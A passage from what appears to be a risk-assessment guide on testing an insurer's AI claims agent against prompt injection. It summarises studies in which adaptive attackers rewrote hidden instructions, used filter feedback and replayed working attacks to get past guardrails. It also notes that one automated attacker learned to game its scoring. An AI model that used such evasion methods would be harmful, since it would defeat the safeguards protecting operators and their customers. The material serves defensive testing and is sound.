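The claims agent is a much smaller case. With four combinations of controls, four kinds of attack and 1,000 draws, the insurer needs 16,000 profit calculations, which a spreadsheet can do in seconds. Camacho and colleagues needed about ten minutes on an ordinary laptop to evaluate their twelve packages. An insurer will usually need much longer to find out what a forged invoice costs.

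## Testing controls against attackers who adapt

The profit comparison for the claims agent used two success rates for hidden instructions once the filter is in place: 2% for those already in circulation and 8% for reworded ones. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. The insurer can measure the rate for reworded instructions only by asking people to try to beat the filter.

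### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks prepared without regard to the control. In an adaptive test, the attackers know the control or can probe it, and they revise their attacks to get past it.

Suppose the insurer runs both tests on a copy of the claims agent with invented customers. An attack succeeds only if it gets past the filter and the agent pays. The testers first send 500 known attacks, and 10 succeed (2%). Then they study the filter and make 500 attempts of their own, changing the wording as they learn, and 40 succeed (8%).

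The static test is inexpensive, easy to repeat and the same for every product. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of static tests for AI agents, fixes the attacks because a comparison means little if one defence faces stronger attacks than another. It leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns. The insurer could use a test like this to reject a poor filter or to check that an update hasn't broken a good one, but not to estimate how often a fraud ring would succeed.

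The gap between the two kinds of test can be much wider than in the invented example. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports tests of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. While doing an ordinary office task, the agent came across planted text meant to make it do something harmful. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. They wrote the attacks using some of the tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% doesn't come from tuning an attack to the test tasks.

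Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of them had reported success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rate was above 90% for most of the twelve. Four were filters, like the insurer's, and these are the results for them on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Filter | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to first success |
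|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |

The adaptive attacker was a program that could send up to 800 queries in each scenario and saw the filter's verdict and confidence score each time. The static attack was a single standard text, so part of the gap comes from the extra attempts, and the 90% is not a fraudster's chance of success with one email. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how hard it would be. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

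The researchers also left out defences that make an agent fix its plan before it reads any outside text, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Such defences suit fewer tasks. The study gives strong reason not to rely on a filter alone, but it doesn't cast doubt on a payment limit that ordinary software enforces.

### What to fix before the test starts

Testers who make up the rules as they go can arrive at almost any success rate. The insurer should settle five things before anybody sends an attack:

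| Decision | The insurer's plan |
|---|---|
| What the testers know | How the filter works, the payment ceiling and which claims staff check |
| What feedback they get | The agent's reply and whether it paid |
| Budget | 500 attempts over two weeks, in 50 sequences of ten |
| What counts as success | The agent pays a claim that it should have refused |
| When they stop | After all 500 attempts, whatever the results |

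Each sequence starts with a new idea, which the tester revises after every reply.

**Knowledge.** The testers know as much as the disgruntled employee in the threat model, whom a fraud ring could pay. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against one of the twelve defences 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so secrecy alone had protected it very little.

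**Feedback.** In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in simulated tasks. In three of the tasks, with 15 attempts per contest, attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they had a record of their earlier attempts and the replies, and in none of 36 without it. Under the insurer's plan, testers don't get the filter's confidence score because claimants never see it. But if the supplier sells the filter to anyone, a fraud ring could buy a copy and see the score, so the testers should have it too.

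An attacker's success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. In the main part of the same study, attackers succeeded on their first attempt in at most 1% of contests against any of the three defending models. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8% of contests, and the rate was still rising when the contests ended. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker, reports the attacker's success rate by number of attempts.

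**Success.** A hidden instruction that passes the filter but is ignored by the agent costs the insurer nothing, so the testers shouldn't count it as a success. Many researchers use software to judge whether an attack worked, but the software makes mistakes. Nasr and colleagues found that their attack program sometimes learned to raise its score without defeating the defence, so they checked all the attacks by hand. The insurer can check whether an attack worked by looking at the test system's payment records.

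A team that stops as soon as an attack works tends to overstate the success rate, and one that gives up after a week with few successes may understate it. If the insurer also wants to know how long a first success takes, the testers can record which attempt first succeeded and keep testing.

The plan should also state what each result would mean. The test protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out what researchers should conclude if the defences hold and if they fail. The insurer might agree in advance to lower the payment ceiling before launch if attacks succeed above a set rate. Managers find it harder to explain away a bad result when they have already said what it would mean.

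### Two defences that their developers retested

Some AI agents load "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. A malicious skill can make the agent leak data or damage files. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-as-Skill*, built a guard that has the agent check each risky action against what the user asked for. They first tested the guard with attacks that predated the finished version. Then they tested the finished guard with attack software that received feedback on each failure and had three rounds to refine its attack. The software also had three rounds against an agent with no guard.

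| Type of attack | Static, no guard | Static, with guard | Adaptive, no guard | Adaptive, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of private data | 67.7% | 6.2% | 43.3% | 8.3% |
| Skills that misrepresent what they do | 41.2% | 5.9% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The static results make the guard look equally good against both types. Under adaptive attack, it cut the success rate for private data by about four fifths, but the rate for misleading skills by less than one fifth. Yang and colleagues built the static and adaptive samples differently, so the rise from 5.9% to 43.3%, though far too large to ignore, isn't a clean measure of what adaptation achieved.

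Across all six types of attack, the guard cut adaptive success from 45.1% to 22.9%. An assessor who saw only that average would miss the weak spot. Models can also have opposite weaknesses. In one set of tests by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gave away a secret in 38 of 60 contests but never accepted a forged approval, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave away the secret in 12 and accepted the forgery in 47. The insurer should therefore report false payments and leaked records separately.

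In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) retested a defence that limits an agent's actions based on the user's request and past runs of similar tasks. The defence also tracks the combined effect of those actions. The attackers had a description of the defence, the user's request and a list of the agent's tools. In two of the tests, they also saw what happened in each run and could use up to 200 runs per task.

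| Attack | No defence | With RATION | With RATION after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 42.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Written for RATION, never revised | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Revised after each run, first method | 64.5% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Revised after each run, second method | 42.2% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

The attack that drew on knowledge of the defence but was never revised did worse than the standard attacks. Du and colleagues suggest that this is because the standard attacks had already been refined repeatedly against another agent. With feedback, the success rate roughly doubled. Every success by the two revised methods went through a part of the system that the threat model had treated as trustworthy. When Du and colleagues protected that part and let the attackers optimise their attacks again, the success rate fell to 1.2%.

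Du and colleagues reasonably treat the weakness as outside the scope of their defence, but the organisation that runs the agent still bears any resulting loss. If the insurer's testers ignored the filter and found an easy way to alter the repair-price feed, the insurer would need to protect the feed and correct its threat model.

### Who should run the test

A filter's developers should attack it first because they know it best, but their result shouldn't be the one in the risk register. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' papers. Even careful developers tend to test in ways that favour their product. Du and colleagues optimised attacks only against RATION and then reused them against rival defences, which they acknowledge may understate the rivals' vulnerability.

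For the claims agent, a suitable team might include a security tester who knows language models, a fraud investigator, and an outsider who has never seen the threat model. They should report to the risk team rather than the head of claims, who wants the agent to launch.

Any team tends to test the ideas it already has, so using several attackers helps. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models and found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone, although the three also had three times as many attempts. The insurer could divide its 50 sequences among three testers who don't compare notes until the second week, and reserve ten sequences for ideas that aren't in the threat model.

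People can also find attacks that software misses. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, participants collectively beat all 29 scenarios that the attack program also attempted, while the program beat 69%. Only three people attempted every scenario. One beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The advantage came from having many people, which is hard for one company to reproduce. The comparison dates from 2025, and attack software may have improved since.

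An open competition is one way to get many people to attack a system. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI developers. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In all, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

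Participants knew exactly which action they had to cause and could read the agent's conversation up to that point, which real attackers usually can't. They couldn't continue the conversation after the agent replied. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A few skilled people also had a large influence. Four of the five attack templates that worked most widely each came from a single participant.

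### From one attempt to many

A fraudster who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Over ten attempts, the known attacks have a 1 − 0.98^10 = 18% chance of getting at least one payment, and the adaptive attacks have a 1 − 0.92^10 = 57% chance. A success rate that looks tolerable for one email can be alarming when a fraudster can send many.

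However, attempts are rarely independent. CAISI tried to make its test agent carry out five harmful tasks, and the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. It then repeated each attack 25 times. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one success would have been practically certain, but the average rose only to 80%. Some tasks were much harder than others, and repeating an attack that hardly ever works adds little.

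The competition shows the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario if participants had spread them evenly. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 80% of scenarios, but participants succeeded in 13 of the 37 (35%).

Learning has the opposite effect, because a fraudster's tenth attempt may be much better than the first. The insurer's test can capture both effects because the testers worked in 50 sequences of ten attempts. If all 40 successes fell in four sequences, because four ideas worked every time and the rest never did, only 8% of the sequences contained a success. If the successes fell in 40 different sequences, the figure is 80%. Both are compatible with a success rate of 8% per attempt, so the insurer should report the measured share of sequences with at least one success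 instead of the 57%.

Success rates per attempt also depend on what people do after they succeed. The competition run by Nasr and colleagues awarded prizes for the shortest working attacks, so participants had good reason to keep submitting variations on an attack that worked. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with one filter in place, compared with 9.3% with no defence. A filter is very unlikely to help an attacker, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted.

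### When no attack succeeds

Suppose none of the 500 adaptive attempts had worked. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, the assessors look for the *p* at which 500 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.6%

This is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. In the earlier example, fraudsters make 500 attempts a year, so a rate of 0.6% would mean about three false payments, or £6,000.

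The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, so it doesn't cover ideas that nobody on the team had. It also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers had tried 25 ideas in 20 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea worked or failed together, they would effectively have run 25 tests, and the upper bound would be about 11%.

The insurer should give a range for other results too. With 40 successes in 500 attempts, the 95% range is about 6% to 11%, again assuming independence. Small tests give much wider ranges. Jain and colleagues saw 9 successes in 15 contests, which gives a range of 36% to 80%.

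### What a success costs the attacker

An ordinary success rate counts success on the first attempt the same as success on the last permitted attempt. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes giving less credit for successes that take more steps. A simpler option for an insurer is to report the attempts, hours and money needed for the first success alongside the success rate.

If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1/*p* of them on average before one works. For the claims agent:

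| Attack | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Average cost to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, no filter | £20 | 20% | £100 |
| Reworded instructions, with filter | £60 | 8% | £750 |
| Fabricated evidence | £40 | 10% | £400 |

The filter makes a successful prompt injection seven and a half times as expensive, a benefit that the 8% doesn't measure. An attack that costs £750 is still profitable if it gains the attacker £2,000, but not if it gains £500. It also costs more than fabricating evidence.

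The figure can mislead when some testers never succeed. Nasr and colleagues report a median of 82 queries to first success for PIGuard on GPT-5 Mini, but they leave out the 51% of scenarios in which 800 queries weren't enough. The median across all scenarios would therefore be more than 800. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) counts each failed run at its full budget. That is better, but it still understates the number of attempts needed, because a failed run might have needed far more. The insurer can report such cases as "more than 200 attempts".

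Repeating a successful attack may also take much less effort than finding it. Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same model, and 67% of the replays worked. If the claims agent behaved similarly, a ring that had found one good wording could send it in twenty claims and collect about £27,000, unless somebody noticed. The 8% is much too low for that ring. The testers should therefore resend every successful attack several times and report how often it works again.

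### How a careful test can still mislead

**Exhausted budgets.** A report of "no successful attacks" may only mean that the testers ran out of time. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the maximum budget. In the public competition, successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. A reviewer should ask whether the success rate had levelled off when the test ended.

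**Testing only the model.** The insurer's supplier may offer test results for the language model alone, but fraudsters attack the whole system, including the filter, the claims software and the staff. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every team wrote its own software around the same model. Success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the teams' defences. The surrounding software can make a system safer or less safe than its model, so the insurer has to test the combination it will use. Public tests have also started to cover the software around the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest, with large prizes, for prompt injections that work on agent software in commercial use.

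A test of a filter should include honest users as well as attackers, because a filter that blocked every email would stop every attack. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. The insurer should run a few hundred honest claims through the same system and report how many the filter wrongly stops.

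**Model updates.** After the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on several models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The replay was a static test because nobody had revised the attacks for the newer model, though that model may well be safer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also resisted older attacks better than its predecessor, until CAISI wrote new ones.

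Changing the model can also make the system more vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. If the insurer moved the claims agent to a cheaper model, fraudsters might already have attacks that work on it. The test report should name the exact versions of the model and the filter, and the insurer should treat the 8% as out of date once either changes.

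## Estimating the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept it

After testing, the insurer knows roughly how often attacks on the claims agent succeed. To estimate the remaining risk, it also needs to know how many attempts to expect in a year and how much each success would cost. Any of these three figures can change when the insurer adds a control, so the insurer needs a separate risk estimate for each set of controls it might use.

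### A range for the claims agent

The basic calculation is:

Yearly loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Earlier estimates used a figure of 500 attempts a year. The true number is hard to estimate because nobody counts the attempts that go unnoticed. Suppose investigators identified 200 attempts on small claims last year and believe they spot at least one in five. The true number would then be between 200 and 1,000.

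The displacement calculation showed which route fraudsters would take under each control, and therefore the average loss per attempt. With the filter, for example, they would use fabricated evidence, for an average loss of 10% × £2,000 = £200. Suppose the board will tolerate an average fraud loss of £60,000 a year.

| Controls | Loss per attempt | Loss at 200 attempts | Loss at 1,000 attempts | Attempts at which the loss reaches £60,000 |
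|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £400 | £80,000 | £400,000 | 150 |
| Filter | £200 | £40,000 | £200,000 | 300 |
| £500 limit | £100 | £20,000 | £100,000 | 600 |
| Both | £50 | £10,000 | £50,000 | 1,200 |

Only the two controls together stay within the tolerance across the whole range.

At any given number of attempts, the filter leaves twice the loss of the limit and four times the loss of both controls together. The ranges overlap because the filter's £40,000 and the limit's £100,000 assume different numbers of attempts. If the success rates are right, the insurer can therefore be confident about the ranking but still very unsure about the amounts.

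The number of attempts may also depend on the controls. A fraudster makes £160 per attempt with the filter in place, £80 with the limit and £10 with both. If lower profits discourage some fraudsters, the gaps between the options would be even wider.

### FAIR and simulation

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a widely used version of this calculation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most mature attempt to measure cyber risk the way actuaries measure insurance risk. Its main inputs are the frequency of threat events (here, attempted frauds), vulnerability (the chance that an attempt succeeds) and the size of the loss.

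The assessor gives each input a range and runs a simulation like the one Huwyler proposes. For the claims agent with both controls, one draw might combine 640 attempts, a 9% success rate and £500 per payment, which gives a loss of £28,800. If every number of attempts from 200 to 1,000 is equally likely and the other inputs stay fixed, the average loss is within the tolerance in about 13% of draws with the filter alone, half with the limit alone and all with both.

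A simulation can also show how bad an unlucky year might be. With both controls and 1,000 attempts, the insurer expects 100 false payments. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of losing more than £60,000 is about 2%. But a forged invoice that works once may work again. If attempts come in batches of ten that all succeed or all fail together, the chance rises to about 20%, although the average loss is still £50,000. The board should therefore say whether its tolerance applies to the average or to a bad year.

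FAIR doesn't predict how attackers will respond. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that models built on past data quickly become obsolete because attackers constantly adapt. The insurer can still use FAIR if it enters the adaptive test results and reruns the simulation for each set of controls.

### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues note that simple FAIR-style models often treat their inputs as independent. This can understate the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fraud ring has a copy of the filter. With the copy, the ring would make 900 attempts with a 15% success rate. Without the copy, the ring would make 300 attempts with a 5% success rate. Multiplying the average number of attempts (600) by the average success rate (10%) gives 60 false payments. The correct average is 75, because the high number of attempts and the high success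 rate occur together.

A Bayesian network, the diagram of linked probabilities that Wang and Neil used, can represent this. One box would stand for whether the ring has a copy of the filter, and arrows would run from it to the boxes for attempts and success rate.

The insurer can also update a network as evidence arrives. In the earlier example of adversarial risk analysis, there was a 60% chance that fraudsters would respond to the filter by switching to fabricated evidence, and the expected loss was £92,000. Suppose investigators examine one attempted fraud and conclude that it used fabricated evidence, and that they identify the method correctly 80% of the time. The chance that fraudsters have switched rises to:

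(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%

The expected loss rises to about £97,000.

A network includes the attackers' response only if the person building it draws an arrow from the control to the attackers' choice of route. Large networks are also hard to fill in. A box with four yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 16 combinations. Jackson and colleagues list getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one of the method's main problems.

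### Scenario models and expert estimates

When there are few records, assessors can describe a specific attack and ask experts to estimate each part of it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray works for SaferAI, an AI risk organisation. The team calculated the yearly harm from each attack as:

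Attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate each attack's chance of success, they divided it into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious software. They estimated the chance that each step would succeed if the previous one had, and multiplied these chances together. They did this first for attackers without useful AI, and then for attackers whose AI could solve progressively harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks.

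Nine cybersecurity experts provided the AI estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values and a level of confidence, then discussed the results with the others and estimated again. This took so much work that Murray and colleagues used a language model to play five experts for the other eight scenarios. In each draw of the simulation, they took all the inputs from the same expert, which preserves any links between that expert's answers.

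The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the language model often giving narrower ranges than the original estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than probabilities. An insurer in a similar position should probably spend more time finding out how many attempts it faces than refining its estimate of how often they succeed.

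These models include attackers' responses to better AI but not defenders' responses to attackers. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and they warn that the models will need constant revision. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help set priorities.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose broader bands for harms with little or no history. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and connections, and describe how each could lead to harm. They break each scenario into steps and estimate their conditional probabilities. For a leak of medical records from the claims agent, the calculation might be:

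- a 1 in 10 chance that somebody tries this year
- a 1 in 20 chance that the agent opens the wrong record if somebody tries
- a 1 in 10 chance that it sends the record out if it has opened it

Together these give a chance of 1 in 2,000. The assessors use this figure only to choose one of nine likelihood bands, so they don't have to defend its exact value. They also choose one of six severity levels, and a matrix converts the pair into a risk level. If they still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest estimate. They also report the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so that several mild risks can't hide a severe one.

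This approach suits the medical records better than the false payments. The insurer is almost certain to make at least one false payment whichever controls it chooses, so every option would fall in the top likelihood band. The assessors also estimate each scenario separately, so if a control blocks one route, they have to remember to raise the likelihood of the routes that attackers might use instead.

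### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models. According to Jackson and colleagues, Measure 3.3 of the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining the term. They report that experts have not agreed on what qualifies, so a developer could reasonably cite either of the approaches above.

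The measure applies to providers of the most advanced models, so it would not cover an insurer that only uses one. But if the claims agent's supplier has signed the code, the insurer can ask what the supplier assumes about attackers in its risk model. The insurer won't get a fraud estimate from the answer, because the supplier is modelling harm to society rather than losses to one customer.

### Safety cases for safeguards

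A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. Its method estimates risk from the time it takes to get past the safeguards.

The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests, records how long each person takes, and adds the time a real user would lose to account bans. Experts then estimate how many people try to cause the harm each year, how long they persist, and how their chance of success grows with time. The safeguards delay that growth. If a novice with an unprotected assistant would reach a given chance of success after 30 days, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60, the novice reaches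 it after 90.

In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year, and each success causes £10 million of damage. Half of the novices give up after 30 days and the rest after 90.

| | Chance of success within 30 days | Chance of success within 90 days | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 2% | £1 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4% | 10% | £7 million |
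| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 4% | £2 million |

The assistant adds £6 million of expected harm without safeguards and £1 million with them. The developer would compare the £1 million with its threshold.

This method handles adaptation better than a fixed percentage does, because the red team adapts and the benefit of the safeguards depends on how long people persist. However, the number of attempts each year is fixed in the model. An easy and well-publicised way past the safeguards might attract more people, while strong safeguards might lead some to use another company's assistant instead. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false but say that developers can make all of them cautious, for example by assuming a high number of attempts.

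Their developer also keeps the red team working after launch and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after somebody found a way past all the safeguards, so a month was fast enough. A month would be far too slow for the claims agent, which can pay a false claim as soon as it arrives. The insurer can still use the same argument structure, with "the average loss will stay below £60,000" as the main claim and evidence for each assumption that supports it.

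### Recent scoring tools

Several recent tools produce a risk score with less work. Most treat the attackers' behaviour as an input that somebody else has to supply.

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) gives each attack a risk score out of 10. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the system and one type of attacker, and the answers determine how feasible each attack is. FRAME multiplies this feasibility by the average success rate of similar attacks in published research, then combines the result with a rating for impact. A language model extracted the success rates from the papers, with an average accuracy of 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so the data may be a poor guide to prompt injection.

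FRAME also rescales each attack's feasibility against the most and least feasible attacks on its list. If a control makes the most feasible attack harder, the other attacks' scores can rise even if every attacker carries on as before. The rescaling causes this rise, which can be mistaken for displacement.

Huwyler's taxonomy lists "adaptive attacks" as one of its 53 threats, under attacks that mislead a model with harmful inputs. But attackers can adapt when using almost any of the other methods, so an assessor who treats adaptation as a separate threat could leave it out of the estimates for prompt injection and data theft.

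*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a tool, based on the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, that rates how feasible each attack technique is instead of estimating its likelihood. Controls get a score from 0 to 3 based on evidence such as configuration files and security scans, and fixed rules convert these scores into a feasibility level for each technique. Two assessors with the same control scores will get the same feasibility levels, and an auditor can trace those levels back to the evidence. The tool doesn't model how often attackers try, what they gain or how they adapt.

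When Huang and colleagues simulated stronger controls on five open-source projects, the total scores fell. In one project, the number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from two to nine. But the worst remaining technique was as risky as before. If an attacker can switch techniques, that worst case may be more informative than the total.

The last two tools are formulas for residual risk. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, measures an AI agent's risk from how uncertain its beliefs are, how quickly they change and how large its losses could be. Dixon then multiplies the result by a constant:

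Residual risk = (1 − control effectiveness) × original risk

Dixon suggests estimating effectiveness from incident counts. If human approval cuts unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, its effectiveness is 0.8 and 20% of the risk remains.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) calculates residual risk by multiplying five factors, including the frequency and severity of the threat, and dividing by the effectiveness of the controls. It calculates effectiveness with a Markov model, which simulates how a system moves between states such as safe, compromised and recovered. In its example of a bank's AI agent, controls reduced the chance of catastrophe by a factor of 1.339. Dividing by 1.339 is about the same as multiplying by 1 − 0.25, so this is also a constant multiplier, though its derivation is more detailed.

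| Tool | Source of likelihood | Can a control's effect change once attackers respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Questionnaire and published success rates | Only if the owner changes the answers or new research changes the success rates |
| Huwyler | Experts and past data | Only if assessors estimate the frequencies again |
| Huang and colleagues | None, only feasibility levels | No, but the worst remaining technique stays visible |
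| Dixon | The agent's uncertainty and possible losses | Only after new incident counts |
| Karim and colleagues | Threat frequency that the assessor enters | Only if the assessor changes the inputs for each attack path |

### Why a constant multiplier fails

Suppose the insurer uses Dixon's formula for the filter. The static test suggests an effectiveness of 0.9, so at 500 attempts the formula gives a residual risk of £20,000. But the loss is £100,000 once fraudsters switch to fabricated evidence, so the filter's real effectiveness is 0.5.

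This is the same mistake as treating the chance of an attack as fixed. The 0.9 is accurate only if fraudsters keep sending the attacks the filter was built to stop.

Waiting for real incidents helps only if the insurer counts all successful fraud, whatever the method. If it counts only successful prompt injections, the number falls to zero when fraudsters switch to another method. The formula would then give the filter an effectiveness of 1 and a residual risk of zero, even though the insurer was losing £100,000 a year.

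Combining correct effectiveness figures for individual controls can still give the wrong total loss. For example, a photograph and invoice check might stop all fabricated evidence but save nothing on its own, because fraudsters prefer hidden instructions when there is no filter. Its effectiveness is therefore 0. Multiplying the two controls' figures gives £200,000 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0) = £100,000. But with both in place, fraudsters would go back to reworded instructions and the loss would be £80,000, so adding the check to the filter would save £20,000 a year.

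Assuming that a control reduces losses by a constant fraction works well enough for accidents. If a second reader catches 80% of misread dates, the errors won't change to avoid detection. Attackers can switch to another method when a control blocks the first, so the insurer should estimate their losses separately for each combination of controls. Ten controls have 1,024 combinations, but the insurer only needs to estimate the few it might realistically choose.

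### Writing down the decision

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to record the steps in each scenario, the main assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, and how far the result depends on each assumption. The insurer's entry for false payments could fit on one page:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Launch with the filter and the £500 limit |
| Estimate | An average loss of £10,000 to £50,000 a year |
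| Tolerance | An average loss of £60,000 a year |
| Attempts | 200 to 1,000 a year, based on last year's cases and investigators' estimate of how many they miss |
| Attackers' response | Fraudsters switch to fabricated evidence, which succeeds 10% of the time |
| Human review | Staff catch nearly all false claims above £500 |
| Not included | Leaked records and fraud through the call centre, which have their own entries |
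| Accepted by | The chief risk officer, with the date |

The head of claims wants the agent to launch, so someone else should decide whether to accept this risk. The old risk matrix doesn't settle who, because the score depends on which loss the assessors count. At least one false payment is almost certain, so the likelihood is 5. The severity is 1 if the assessors count a single £500 payment and could be 3 if they count the year's total. The score could therefore be 5, which the chief risk officer can accept, or 15, which would stop the launch. The insurer should replace the score with the estimated loss and say who can accept a loss of that size.

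The record should also state what would reverse the decision. At 1,000 attempts, any one of these changes would bring the average loss to £60,000:

- Fabricated evidence succeeds 12% of the time instead of 10% (1,000 × 0.12 × £500).
- Staff miss 3% of false £2,000 claims, which would make those claims more profitable for fraudsters than £500 ones (1,000 × 0.03 × £2,000).
- The number of attempts rises by a fifth, to 1,200 (1,200 × 0.10 × £500).

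The chief risk officer should know that these margins are narrow. Even if 500 test attempts gave a success rate of exactly 10%, the 95% confidence interval would be about 8% to 13%, so the insurer couldn't rule out the first change with a test of that size. The officer might still accept the risk, since 1,000 is the top of the range for the number of attempts.

The insurer may decide not to launch the agent even when the remaining risk is within the tolerance, if the extra human reviews cost more than the agent saves.

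A fraudster could use some of the record, such as the wordings that got past the filter, the rules for choosing which claims staff check, and the number of similar claims that triggers an alert. The insurer can keep these in a restricted annex for the risk team, auditors and the engineers who need them. Directors need the range, the assumptions and the conditions for reversal, but not the working attacks. Jackson and colleagues also favour tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different levels of detail.

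The insurer doesn't need to keep every control secret. Fraudsters can discover the payment limit for themselves, and the bank account check may deter more of them if they know about it. The testers knew how the filter worked, so the 8% success rate for reworded instructions doesn't depend on keeping the filter secret.

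## Keeping the assessment current as attackers change

The chief risk officer accepted the claims agent's residual risk using figures that could be wrong within months. Fraudsters may find wordings that the testers missed, or a new tool may make forgery cheaper. NIST now advises organisations to expect such changes, based on a mathematical proof.

### A proof about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, who led the writing of NIST's attack taxonomy, set out the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. He asks whether any fixed set of guardrails can stop people from getting an AI system to do what its operator has forbidden.

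In the proof, a policy determines which prompts the operator wants to block, and an adversarial prompt is any text the policy forbids. A checker is a program that helps enforce the policy. It takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts the statement only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

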